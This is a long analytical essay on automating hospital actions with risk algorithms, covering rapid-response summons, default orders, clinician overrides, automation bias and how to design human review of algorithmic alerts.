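A nurse who gets dozens of pop-ups in a shift may stop reading them, and the nurses at Duke ignored most of their NEWS alerts. Hospitals still use pop-ups because clinicians are more likely to overlook quieter displays, a difference that one randomised trial measured for suicide risk. Kaiser Permanente instead sends its deterioration alerts to trained nurses outside the hospital, which it says spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions (Kaiser Permanente, 2020). But their review takes time, and they can see the record but not the patient.

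A default order is harder to stop than a pop-up because a doctor has to notice it, disagree with it and cancel it before somebody carries it out. Even a doctor with good reason to cancel the order may let it stand because the computer placed it (automation bias).

Software already does some things without a clinician's involvement, and staff may not notice. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), one Duke system pages staff when a patient's risk crosses the threshold, then silences all notifications about that patient for six hours. The pause spares staff repeated alarms and gives new data time to arrive. But if the system pages staff about a patient at noon and she gets worse at two, it won't send another page, even though no clinician has decided that she in particular can do without one. Ward staff can still call for help, but they may not if they take the silence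 to mean that she is well.

### Automatic summons in New Jersey

The main recent evidence on direct summons comes from a July 2026 *NEJM AI* paper in which Nahass, Hanna and colleagues evaluated the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes the setup. In 2023 a committee at the largest teaching hospital checked how often the alerts fired and whether they identified the right patients. It adjusted the alerts because they were too sensitive, and settled on three bands: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59, and red from 60.

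A red score triggers a text message to the rapid response team, a small group with critical care skills. The message gives the main reason for the alert. The committee chose to alert the team rather than the patient's own nurse or doctor to avoid delay and extra administrative work. After a pilot, the health system tried the alerts in three more hospitals whose teams had different members, and extended them to all its hospitals in March 2024. It also wrote a guideline stating that the tool supports doctors' judgement and does not replace it.

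The software does not send messages about patients who are already getting intensive care, have chosen comfort care, or have had a rapid response or a sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports on 23,132 high-risk patients. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. Adjusted for differences in the patients' risk, the odds of death fell by 18% (odds ratio 0.82). Staff activated the response team in 25.3% of these patients' stays before and 37.5% after, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

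An 18% fall in the odds of death means a smaller percentage fall in deaths. The death rate fell from 23.1% (odds of 0.300) to 18.6% (odds of 0.229), so the unadjusted odds fell by 24%. Adjustment reduced that to 18%, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill to begin with. Applying the adjusted ratio to the original death rate would lower it from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or roughly 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, compared with 4.5 before adjustment.

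The message summoning the team went out without a clinician's approval, but people still decided whether to act on it. Even after the change, 62.5% of high-risk stays had no team activation. The built-in exceptions account for some of these, and in others the team may have looked at the record and judged that no visit was needed.

### Why the summons cannot take all the credit

In one programme, the hospitals trained staff, made them more alert to deterioration, added alerts to the electronic record and began notifying response teams. Comparing death rates before and after the programme measures the combined effect of these changes. To separate the effect of training from that of notifying response teams, the researchers would need hospitals that had only one of them. Stephen O'Mahony, one of the study's senior authors, said that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership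 around the algorithm", and RWJBarnabas Health also credits the likely benefit to the combination.

Pennic writes that the alerts drove the reduction in deaths and that the study proved early visits prevent unnecessary intensive care. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, claims only an association, which the study's design better supports.

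Other changes in the same hospitals may also have saved lives. According to AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, the health system had introduced a sepsis alert and begun reviewing patients' deaths to learn from them. It was still moving its hospitals onto the Epic record system in 2024, and a new record system changes how staff work and what they write down.

The number of team activations gives another reason for doubt. Per 100 high-risk stays, there were 12.2 more activations and, by the adjusted estimate, about 3.3 fewer deaths. If the additional activations alone prevented those deaths, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life, which is a lot to expect of a bedside visit. Teams could also have prevented some deaths by reaching patients sooner than they otherwise would have, which would not add to the count of activations. Still, it seems more likely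 that the training and the other changes prevented some of the deaths.

The programme may also have changed which patients counted as high-risk. The index uses what nurses record, so if trained nurses measured vital signs more often, they would have caught more brief rises above 60. Patients with a brief rise are probably less ill than those whose scores stay high. Including more of them would lower the death rate in the high-risk group without saving anyone, unless the adjustment fully accounted for how ill patients were.

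Patients whose scores peaked just below 60 would make a useful comparison, because they had the same trained staff and the same sepsis alert, but no message went out about them. If deaths fell just as much in that group, the message was probably not the reason for the drop.

Another option is to let the software generate alerts without sending them. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four wards of a New York hospital. The software sent alerts for one group to the patient's nurses and doctors or to a response team, and withheld them for the other group. The study was not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but it could compare patients whose alerts were sent with others whom the same model had flagged over the same period.

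### Do response teams need a human filter?

Hospitals were calling response teams automatically before they had machine-learning scores. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) studied two ward areas of a British district hospital where a monitoring system relayed abnormal vital signs to a response team. Notifications rose from 405 among 2,139 patients to 524 among 2,263, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 (8.1%) to 147 (6.5%).

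The number of patients with an order not to attempt resuscitation also rose, from 99 to 135. A visit from the team can therefore lead to a decision to limit treatment as well as to more treatment. This was another before-and-after study, so the fall in deaths has the same possible explanations as the fall in New Jersey.

In the Kaiser Permanente programme, an automated model scored patients on ordinary wards, and the off-site nurses read the records of those it flagged before deciding whether to contact the hospital's response nurse. The programme started at different times in different hospitals, so *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) could compare patients who set off an alert with patients who would have set one off at hospitals where the programme was not yet running. The adjusted relative risk of death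 within 30 days of an alert was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

By the estimate above, the relative risk in New Jersey was 19.8 / 23.1, or about 0.86. The two studies' figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts deaths within 30 days and the other counts deaths in hospital, but nothing in them suggests that leaving out the nurse's check saved more lives. Neither study was randomised, and Kaiser Permanente likewise credits its result partly to new ways of working and close cooperation among staff.

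The Stanford study of the Epic index better separates the effect of an alert from that of other changes, because patients on either side of the threshold were on the same wards in the same months. Its estimate for deaths is imprecise, however. The main comparison used 953 patients whose highest scores were within 7 points of 65. Gallo and colleagues estimated a fall of 0.4 percentage points in hospital deaths, with a margin of error from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 5.6. That range includes both the New Jersey result and no effect.

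The Stanford estimate for emergencies, its main outcome, passed one important check. When the researchers repeated the comparison with data from wards and periods in which the software calculated scores but did not show them, they found no significant difference at a score of 65. The estimate did depend somewhat on the range of scores used, because its margin of error included zero when the comparison extended to patients more than 9 points from the threshold.

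The two studies also count a call to the response team in opposite ways. At Stanford, a call was one of the emergencies the alert was meant to prevent, while the New Jersey programme was meant to produce more calls. A hospital that switched from the Stanford arrangement to the New Jersey one would look worse by Stanford's measure even if the change saved lives.

Less automation can also work well. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti (2025) tested a model that estimates risk from what nurses record and how often they record it, since nurses check a patient more often when they are worried. The system showed the risk as a colour in the patient list and did not call anyone. Rossetti randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or not. NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% in the units that had it and 0.95% in those that did not, or one fewer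 death for every 250 admissions. Transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter.

This is stronger evidence than any before-and-after study, and it shows that an algorithm can help save lives while clinicians still make every decision. It comes from one of the least automatic arrangements in the table, but it doesn't show that displaying a score works better than summoning staff, because nobody has randomised hospitals between the two with the same model.

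### Two trials in which more action did not help

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson et al., 2021) tested an alert that was almost certain to be right. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors diagnose from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. The software applied the standard definition to patients' test results, so it detected injuries that had already happened rather than predicting them. When a doctor opened the patient's record, a pop-up gave the diagnosis and offered a set of suitable orders.

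The trial randomised 6,030 patients in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with an alert and 20.9% of those without one died, needed dialysis or developed a worse kidney injury. The alerts changed some of what doctors did but made no difference to this outcome.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one. These hospitals contributed only 765 patients, so chance may account for some of the gap, and the measured changes in care did not explain it. If the alert did cause extra deaths, nobody knows how. Doctors may have stopped a drug that the patient needed, or given fluids to someone who already had too much. A hospital that had switched the alert on for everybody would have had no way of detecting the difference. The trial could detect it because it kept a hold-out group of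 patients for whom the software identified the injury but sent no alert.

In *Default Palliative Care Consultation for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients*, Courtright and colleagues (2024) tested default orders for consultations with palliative care specialists, who treat pain and other symptoms and help patients decide what treatment they want. In 11 American hospitals, the system ordered a consultation for patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure, and doctors could cancel it. The hospitals started using the system at different times, in random order.

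Among the 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days, the share who saw a palliative care specialist rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, and these consultations happened about a day sooner. The default clearly changed what staff did, but it did not change length of stay, the trial's main outcome. Deaths in hospital were also similar. More patients left hospital with an order not to attempt resuscitation, and more went on to hospice care.

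A default order can more than double how often an action happens and still leave its value in doubt. Here, success depends on the purpose of the consultation. It failed if it was meant to free beds. The rise in hospice care may be a good sign if the aim was to help patients refuse unwanted treatment, though we cannot tell from hospital records alone whether those patients got what they wanted.

### Should an accurate model act by itself?

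The case for removing the clinician step can be set out as an argument with three premises.

1. The model predicts accurately which patients will have the event.
2. Acting on accurate predictions improves outcomes.
3. Waiting for a clinician delays some of these actions and prevents others.

If all three premises hold, the hospital should let the model act by itself. The last premise is well supported, since clinicians ignore many alerts and some patients deteriorate within the hour. But it doesn't account for the fact that some of the actions clinicians prevent would have been mistakes. Kaiser Permanente employs nurses to screen alerts for that reason.

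The premise about outcomes is the weakest. The kidney alert was about as accurate as an alert can be, and acting on it did not help. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospitals adopt most risk models based on accuracy alone, and that only a small fraction of publications on them examine the effect on patients. Models without such evidence may still benefit patients, but the argument for automation depends on that benefit, and high accuracy does not establish it.

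Accuracy can even rise because the action does harm, as in the earlier radiotherapy example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler invented case shows the arithmetic.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with severe pneumonia, and a model puts 200 of them in a high-risk group. With the usual treatment, 120 of the 200 die, as do 160 of the other 800. The hospital then considers two automatic policies. One keeps high-risk patients out of intensive care on the grounds that they are likely to die anyway, and 190 of the 200 die. The other sends a specialist team to every high-risk patient, and 80 of the 200 die. The other 800 patients do equally well under both policies.

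| | Usual treatment | No intensive care for high-risk patients | Specialist team for high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the high-risk group | 120 | 190 | 80 |
| All deaths | 280 | 350 | 240 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 95% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 43% | 54% | 33% |
| Specificity | 89% | 98% | 84% |
| Area under the curve | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Keeping patients out of intensive care kills 70 people, while sending the team saves 40. But the first policy improves every measure of the model's accuracy and the second makes every measure worse, so a manager who judged the policies by accuracy would keep the first.

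The problem grows if the hospital retrains its model on the new records. The model will then estimate these patients' risk of death at 95%, up from 60%. A doctor who is unsure whether intensive care is worth trying will see the higher figure and may well decide against it. The new records include no high-risk patients who had intensive care, so they cannot show that 80 of the 200 would have survived with it.

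A clinician step offers some protection because it allows exceptions, which full automation removes. Some doctors will disagree with the model and send a few high-risk patients to intensive care, and the hospital can then see that a good number of them live. These patients may be healthier than the rest because doctors chose them, but their survival would still be a reason to ask whether other high-risk patients could live with intensive care.

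A strict rule does offer another way to learn an action's effect, however. When every patient above the threshold gets the action and nobody below it does, researchers can compare patients just above the line with those just below, as at Stanford. In the pneumonia example, patients a point below the line would still go to intensive care, and comparing their survival with that of patients a point above it would reveal the harm. This comparison is harder if doctors often override the rule, so a hospital that automates an action can measure its effect more reliably, provided it makes the comparison. The results reveal little about patients far above the line, who may respond differently.

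Updating the model complicates the method, because earlier patients' outcomes then affect later patients' scores. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues handle this by calculating the score each patient would have had under the versions of the model and threshold used for earlier patients. They then compare patients whose scores would have been similar under all of these versions.

In one simulation, a clinic automatically refers people at high risk of heart disease to a prevention programme and adjusts the threshold so that it refers 30% of patients, which raises the threshold from 10% to about 18%. The method estimates that referral increases attendance by 24.0 percentage points at the final threshold, close to the true figure of 24.7 in the simulated data. Real records contain missing data and changes in care that a simulation can leave out, so hospitals would still have to test whether the method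 works as well in practice.

### What makes an action suitable for automation

A more accurate model doesn't make every action equally safe to automate. Much depends on what the action is, and four features matter especially.

Urgency is the best reason to act without first asking a clinician. If a patient may have a cardiac arrest within the hour, she could die because a doctor took ten minutes to read a message. A palliative care consultation can usually wait until the doctor's morning round. The default order in the 11 hospitals made sense because busy doctors may not think of the consultation at all. A hospital can also remind doctors by asking them to say yes or no by the end of the day, which leaves the decision with them.

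How much harm a mistake does depends partly on whether the action can be reversed. A response team that finds the patient well can leave, but nobody can take back a drug once it is in the bloodstream. A referral is easy to cancel, but the patient may already have spent a week worrying about it. Even when an action is reversible, somebody has to be likely to notice the mistake while there is still time to reverse it.

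The harm, H, in the threshold formula includes the burden that an automatic response places on the patient. An unfamiliar team at the bedside at three in the morning may frighten someone who only has an unusual but harmless heart rate. An automatic palliative care visit that comes before the patient's own doctor has spoken to the family could lead them to conclude that she is dying.

The fourth feature is whether the action is an assessment or a treatment. An automatic assessment brings a clinician to the patient, and that clinician can stop before treatment if the score is wrong or the patient has refused intensive care. If software starts a treatment, the patient may receive it by mistake before anyone has examined her. Assessments can still cause harm by leading to tests and drugs that the patient did not need, and the kidney alert may have done harm although it only gave information and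 suggested orders.

By these standards, calling a response team to a deteriorating patient is one of the better candidates for automation. The need is urgent, the visit is brief and can be ended if it isn't needed, and the team starts by assessing the patient. Automatically giving antibiotics to everyone with a high sepsis score is a worse candidate, even though sepsis is just as urgent, because some patients are allergic and many of those flagged will not have an infection. Software could prepare the order and page a doctor to sign it, which would save nearly as much time as full automation while a doctor still checks each order.

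The case for automation is weakest for rules that withhold care. Hospitals rarely need to refuse intensive care within minutes, and a refusal cannot be reversed once the patient has died. If a hospital wrongly refuses a patient because of such a rule and she dies, its records will show her death as a correct prediction.

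## Clinician judgement and the power to override

Unless software acts entirely alone, a clinician can override it by refusing what it recommends or cancelling what it has started. Whether an override helps the patient depends on what the clinician's judgement adds to the score.

Suppose an algorithm puts a 76-year-old woman's risk of deteriorating within a day at 12%, and her hospital's rule is to move patients above 10% to intensive care. Her doctor wants to keep her on the ward. He could have any of three reasons:

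- He has looked at the same vital signs and blood tests as the algorithm and thinks 12% is too high. This is an estimate of risk.
- He knows that she had just walked back from the bathroom when the nurse counted her breathing. This is knowledge that the record lacks.
- She has told him that she never wants to go back to intensive care. This is a view of what the patient would want.

People call all of these "clinical judgement", but evidence against one may not count against the others. If formulas turn vital signs into probabilities better than doctors do, the doctor should distrust his own estimate, but he should still speak up about the walk to the bathroom. And if the patient refuses intensive care, transferring her would be wrong even if her risk were exactly 12%.

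### Formulas against professionals

The case for deferring to algorithms is mostly about estimates of risk, and it predates the computers that now make them. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed 16 to 20 studies (depending on how strictly one chooses them) that compared professionals' forecasts with those of a formula. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

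*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's accounts of several of these studies. In one, a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students by entering their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, made their own predictions from the same two numbers, more tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The counsellors' predictions correlated with the grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, and the clerk's at 0.45 and 0.70. The differences between the clerk and the counsellors were not significant, so the counsellors had gained nothing measurable from the extra information.

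Another study suggests why. Skilled judges read interviews with new clients and rated several specific features of each case. A crude index combining their ratings predicted the clients' later progress fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 in a fresh sample of 47. When the same judges predicted progress directly from the interviews, they did no better than chance and disagreed with one another. So they noticed what mattered but could not combine it into an accurate prediction. If the same is true on a ward, a nurse's observations may be more useful as an input to the score, as in the model that Rossetti tested, than as a reason to override it.

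*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, adds that a formula always gives the same answer for the same data, whereas people's judgements shift with tiredness and recent experience. Later results mostly matched the early ones. In a 1996 preface to his book, Meehl cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies from many fields by Grove and colleagues, later published in 2000. By his account, the professionals' informal method was more accurate in at most 5% of the studies.

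Meehl also argued on moral grounds that clinicians do not treat a patient well when they forecast an important event in the patient's life with a less accurate and more expensive method because it feels warmer. This argument is persuasive if the clinician contributes only the forecast.

He was careful not to generalise too far from the early studies. Nearly all of them looked at predictions of success in training, return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis, and he knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. Some formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers tested them on the data used to build them, and others were handicapped because their weights were rough guesses.

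Overall accuracy can also hide differences that matter for a decision. An early study of 1,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois compared the predictions of two prison psychiatrists with a simple count of 21 facts about each man. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also set aside doubtful cases, which made their task easier. A parole board would have had good reason to prefer the count when deciding whom to keep in prison, but much less reason when deciding whom it was safe to release.

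### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. In his example, an equation predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would keep the 90% estimate. The equation leaves out broken legs because too few people in the data had one, so a person has to notice the fact and act on it.

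Broken-leg cases, in which a clinician knows a relevant fact that the model lacks, also occur in hospitals. For example, a risk score can jump because an oxygen sensor has slipped off a patient's finger. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a discharge-planning algorithm that classifies a patient as fit to have physiotherapy at home. The patient cannot walk even on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to the bedroom. Anyone who had asked about the patient's home would have seen the problem, but the algorithm had no data on stairs.

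In both cases somebody can check the fact, and its effect is large and obvious. Most of the reasons clinicians depart from a score are much less clear. Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

An early study of 14 counsellors and 543 students had similar findings. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own forecast tended to do worse than the equation, although the result was only borderline statistically significant. The equation did help the weaker counsellors, who predicted as well as the good ones once they could use it.

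Even a doctor who catches most of an algorithm's errors can add more errors than she removes. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A doctor reviews them and corrects 30 of the 50, but she also reverses 5% of the 950 correct recommendations, or about 48. The 20 errors she missed and the 48 she introduced bring the total to 68, up from 50. To reduce the total, she would have to reverse fewer than 30 of the correct recommendations, about 3%.

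This count treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 30 mistakes she caught would each have killed a patient and the 48 she introduced each led only to an unnecessary blood test, her review was worthwhile. It therefore matters a lot whether an override adds a check or cancels one. A hospital that lets nurses call for help when they are worried about a patient with a low NEWS2 score risks some wasted visits, while a doctor who cancels a visit to a patient with a high score risks missing a deterioration. It makes sense to let clinicians add a harmless check on a hunch, but to require evidence closer to the broken-leg example before they cancel one.

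Defenders of clinical expertise object that a rule like this undervalues knowledge that clinicians gain over years and cannot put into words. A nurse, for example, may be right that a patient "looks wrong" long before she can say why. The objection may well be correct, but the judges who read the interviews were also experienced. A hospital can find out which of its staff's hunches are worth following only by recording them and comparing them with what happened to the patients.

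### How people and algorithms do together

Newer studies compare how well a person, an algorithm, and a person helped by the algorithm perform the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual results. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

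Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their review for generative AI, which produces text and images. They drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

| Person with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Whichever did better alone, person or AI | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

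On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The second result matters more for overrides, because in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The average combines two opposite results. In the 2024 experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own, with an effect size of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in identifying birds. People spotting fake reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying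 birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer.

If this carries over to hospitals, a doctor who estimates risk less well than the algorithm is also badly placed to judge when the algorithm is wrong. The same doctor may know far more than the algorithm about what happened in the bathroom or what the patient wants. That suggests dividing the work, so that software calculates the risk and clinicians supply what it lacks. There is little direct evidence for this. Only three experiments in the 2024 review gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better results, but the experiments that divided it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

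Neither review is enough to settle what a ward should do. Their experiments range from doctors reading scans to online workers sorting pictures, and results varied widely. The 2026 review excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, and therefore most of the risk scores hospitals use. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Comparing the combination with the better of the two also assumes that a hospital knows which is better, but it may not know until it has tested both on its own patients.

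### Following bad advice

Overriding a good algorithm too often wastes its predictions. Automation bias leads clinicians to override too rarely, which does the most damage when the algorithm is wrong.

In an experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave clinicians bad AI advice. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part in 2022 and early 2023. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the AI's predictions with explanatory images showing what the model had relied on, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

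Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that advice from an ordinary model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have revealed the bias, but clinicians who saw the explanations did not recover the lost accuracy (University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

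The loss from bad advice was about two and a half times the gain from good advice. On those figures, a hospital would still benefit overall if fewer than about 28% of its cases got bad advice. But a biased model fails the same sort of patient every time. If it goes wrong in people over 80, they bear nearly all the harm while the hospital's average improves.

The clinicians in this study worked from written cases. They could not examine the patient, ask a nurse or talk to the family, so they had little except their own estimate to compare with the AI's. Doctors at the bedside have more information, which might help them resist bad advice, but they also have less time and more interruptions, which could make them more likely to follow it.

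Experience does not seem to protect clinicians from misleading automated advice. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 randomised crossover study in which each clinician worked both with and without AI. The AI made them faster and more accurate overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with its help were linked to its misleading advice, and clinicians at every level of expertise made such errors. In interviews, all the clinicians denied having been misled. In another study, wrong automated readings of heart tracings made readers less accurate. Those researchers suggested that software should offer several possible diagnoses so that the reader has to choose.

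### When is a dismissal right?

Clinicians who see many alerts dismiss most of them, as the Duke nurses did with 86% of theirs. When the event is rare, the share of dismissals that were correct will nearly always look excellent, so that share alone is not enough to assess the clinicians' judgement.

The earlier algorithm flags 1,545 of 10,000 patients, and 60 of the flagged patients go on to have the event. If doctors dismissed 500 of the flags at random, about 481 of those patients would not have the event, so the doctors would be right 96% of the time. But about 19 would have it. At an action threshold of 2%, avoiding 481 needless actions is worth only as much as taking about 10 warranted ones, so the dismissals would do more harm than good. The doctors would have to be right 98% of the time to break even.

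Now suppose clinicians look at every patient and dismiss 60% of the false alarms but only 10% of the true ones. They dismiss 897 flags, of which six were true alarms, and keep 648, of which 54 are correct. The positive predictive value rises from 3.9% to 8.3%, and net benefit rises from the equivalent of 29.7 true positives to 41.9. The useful comparison is therefore between the dismissal rate for patients who go on to have the event and the rate for those who do not. If nurses dismiss 86% of alerts in both groups, their choices are no better than random at telling true alarms from false ones.

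The 2026 cardiac arrest trial described earlier comes closer to showing what real decisions are like. Staff took no action for about 1,500 of the alerted patients, and around 31 of these had a cardiac arrest. Judged case by case, the decision looks right for 98% of them, but whether it was right as a policy depends on the risk threshold for acting. These patients' risk was about 2%, so a service that thinks reassessment is worthwhile at a 1% risk should have seen them, while a service with a 5% threshold could defend not doing so.

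Even this figure could mislead, because some patients may have had their arrest before anyone could reach them, which would count against staff who had made no decision. Patients whom staff saw had arrests about half as often as those they did not see. If that was because staff had chosen patients in less danger, rather than because the care worked, their judgement was worse than picking at random.

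A hospital could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some alerts to trigger a visit automatically and leaving the rest to staff. If staff first recorded for every alert whether they would visit, the hospital could compare how the patients they would have left alone fared with and without a visit.

### What a safeguard requires

The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that it is enough to have a person who must approve each decision or can stop it. Hospitals and software companies often reassure patients with this arrangement, which they call keeping a human "in the loop". Clinicians can let the algorithm's mistakes through by following bad advice, or add new ones by overriding good advice. Certain conditions must hold for a review to have a fair chance of catching the algorithm's mistakes without adding too many new ones.

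The most basic requirement for a real power to override is time. Janhonen and colleagues distinguish decision support from "decision substitution", where the clinician's approval is a formality. They argue that if nobody could assess what went into a recommendation in the time a clinician has, the software has in effect made the decision, even if the vendor calls it decision support. A heavy workload also tends to make approval a formality. A doctor who gets 40 flags in a shift and spends five minutes on each needs more than three hours. If she has half an hour, she will approve or dismiss nearly all of them unread. Kaiser Permanente deals with this by paying nurses to read the flags.

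The reviewer also needs information that the algorithm did not have. If she sees only the same record, she can offer only a rival estimate, the task in which the studies since 1954 give her the least reason for confidence. An explanation of the score does not supply the missing information, as the clinicians who saw the bone-density images found. She could get it by examining the patient, repeating the reading or phoning the family. A remote reviewer who cannot do any of these adds much less, though he may still spot a mistyped number or a note that the software doesn't read.

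The person at the bedside has to have the authority to override an alert. If a junior nurse knows that a sensor has slipped but only a consultant can stand the alert down, the correction may come too late. Some hospitals partly address this by letting senior ward nurses stand down NEWS2 alerts.

Overriding a score must also carry no greater professional risk than following it. If two doctors each lose a patient, one after following the score and the other after overriding it, and only the second has to explain herself to a committee, her colleagues will learn to follow the score even when they have good reason not to. Fear of a lawsuit may add to the pressure. Hospitals sometimes create the same pressure unintentionally by reporting how often each doctor follows the score. A fairer review would examine deaths after both kinds of decision, and what each doctor knew at the time.

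Finally, clinicians need to learn what happened to their patients. The participants in the crossover study who denied being misled had no reason to change. Feedback is easier to get after some decisions than others. If a doctor cancels a visit and the patient stays well, she can see that the visit was probably unnecessary, but if the visit goes ahead, she can't tell whether it kept the patient well. Her shift may also end before the outcome is known, so somebody has to collect the results and send them to her.

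Few busy wards will meet all of these conditions for every flag, and asking a tired doctor to click "approve" 200 times a day protects the hospital's reputation more than its patients. A hospital could instead limit human review to the decisions where it matters most, give those enough time, and let harmless actions go ahead without approval.

One reason to keep clinicians in charge, even where they make forecasts slightly worse, is that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. The fair comparison is then between a person using an algorithm and a person working alone, and the person with the algorithm usually does better. Accountability to the patient is another reason. These reasons support letting the doctor decide what to do, but they don't make her risk estimate more accurate than the algorithm's.

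### One patient, three designs

The woman with a 12% risk shows how much the design of the screen can matter. She might be fine, with a high breathing rate only because she had just walked back from the bathroom. Or the score might be right, and she has an early infection but does not yet look ill.

Suppose first that her doctor sees the score as soon as he opens her record and then decides. This design is the quickest and the best suited to an emergency. If she has an infection, seeing the 12% may lead him to order a test he would otherwise have skipped. If she is fine, he has to think to ask when the nurse counted her breathing. Having seen the score, he may instead read her ordinary tiredness as illness, much as the clinicians in Jabbour's study followed the biased models' predictions.

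The hospital could instead make the transfer go ahead unless the doctor gives a reason to stop it. If he has found out about the bathroom, he can easily write that she had been walking and that a second count was normal. If she has an infection, the only reason he can give is that she looks well. Having to write that down may prompt him to examine her again. The hospital also gets a record of reasons that it can check against outcomes. If patients whose doctors wrote "looks well" deteriorate as often as other flagged patients, it can stop accepting that reason.

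But requiring a reason only from doctors who refuse a transfer makes refusing more work, so a tired doctor may agree to avoid typing. If the form offers a menu of reasons, a tired doctor who does refuse may choose whichever is at the top. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the imbalance but add paperwork.

In the third design, the doctor examines her and enters his own estimate before he sees the score. Say he enters 3% and the screen then shows 12%. He then knows that either he or the algorithm has missed something, and he can look for it. He might repeat the breathing count and find it normal, or order a blood test and find the infection. He may also defend his 3%, which is a risk whenever people commit themselves to an answer. The hospital gains two independent forecasts for each patient, so it can find out which is better and for whom, or average them.

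Asking doctors for their own estimate before showing them the score takes the most time, which would be dangerous if the patient might collapse within the hour. Doctors also cannot enter an estimate for every patient every 15 minutes, so the software would ask only about patients it has flagged, and the request would reveal that the score is high. To prevent this, the software would have to ask about some unflagged patients too. Those estimates would be useful, since a doctor who enters 20% for a patient the algorithm scored at 2% may have found a case it missed.

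On a busy ward at night, showing the score straight away and making it easy to refuse probably works best of the three. Having clinicians enter their own estimate first suits slower decisions, such as a discharge or a referral to a specialist, where a ten-minute delay harms nobody. Requiring a reason for each override works best where the usual action is fairly safe and the hospital wants to learn from the exceptions.

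All three designs fail the woman if she has refused intensive care and nobody checks whether she has. Her doctor would then have to override a correct score, perhaps at night, based on a conversation a colleague had with her the week before. If staff had asked her about intensive care on admission, as suggested earlier, the software could check her answer before recommending a transfer.

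## Consent and notification: must patients be asked or told

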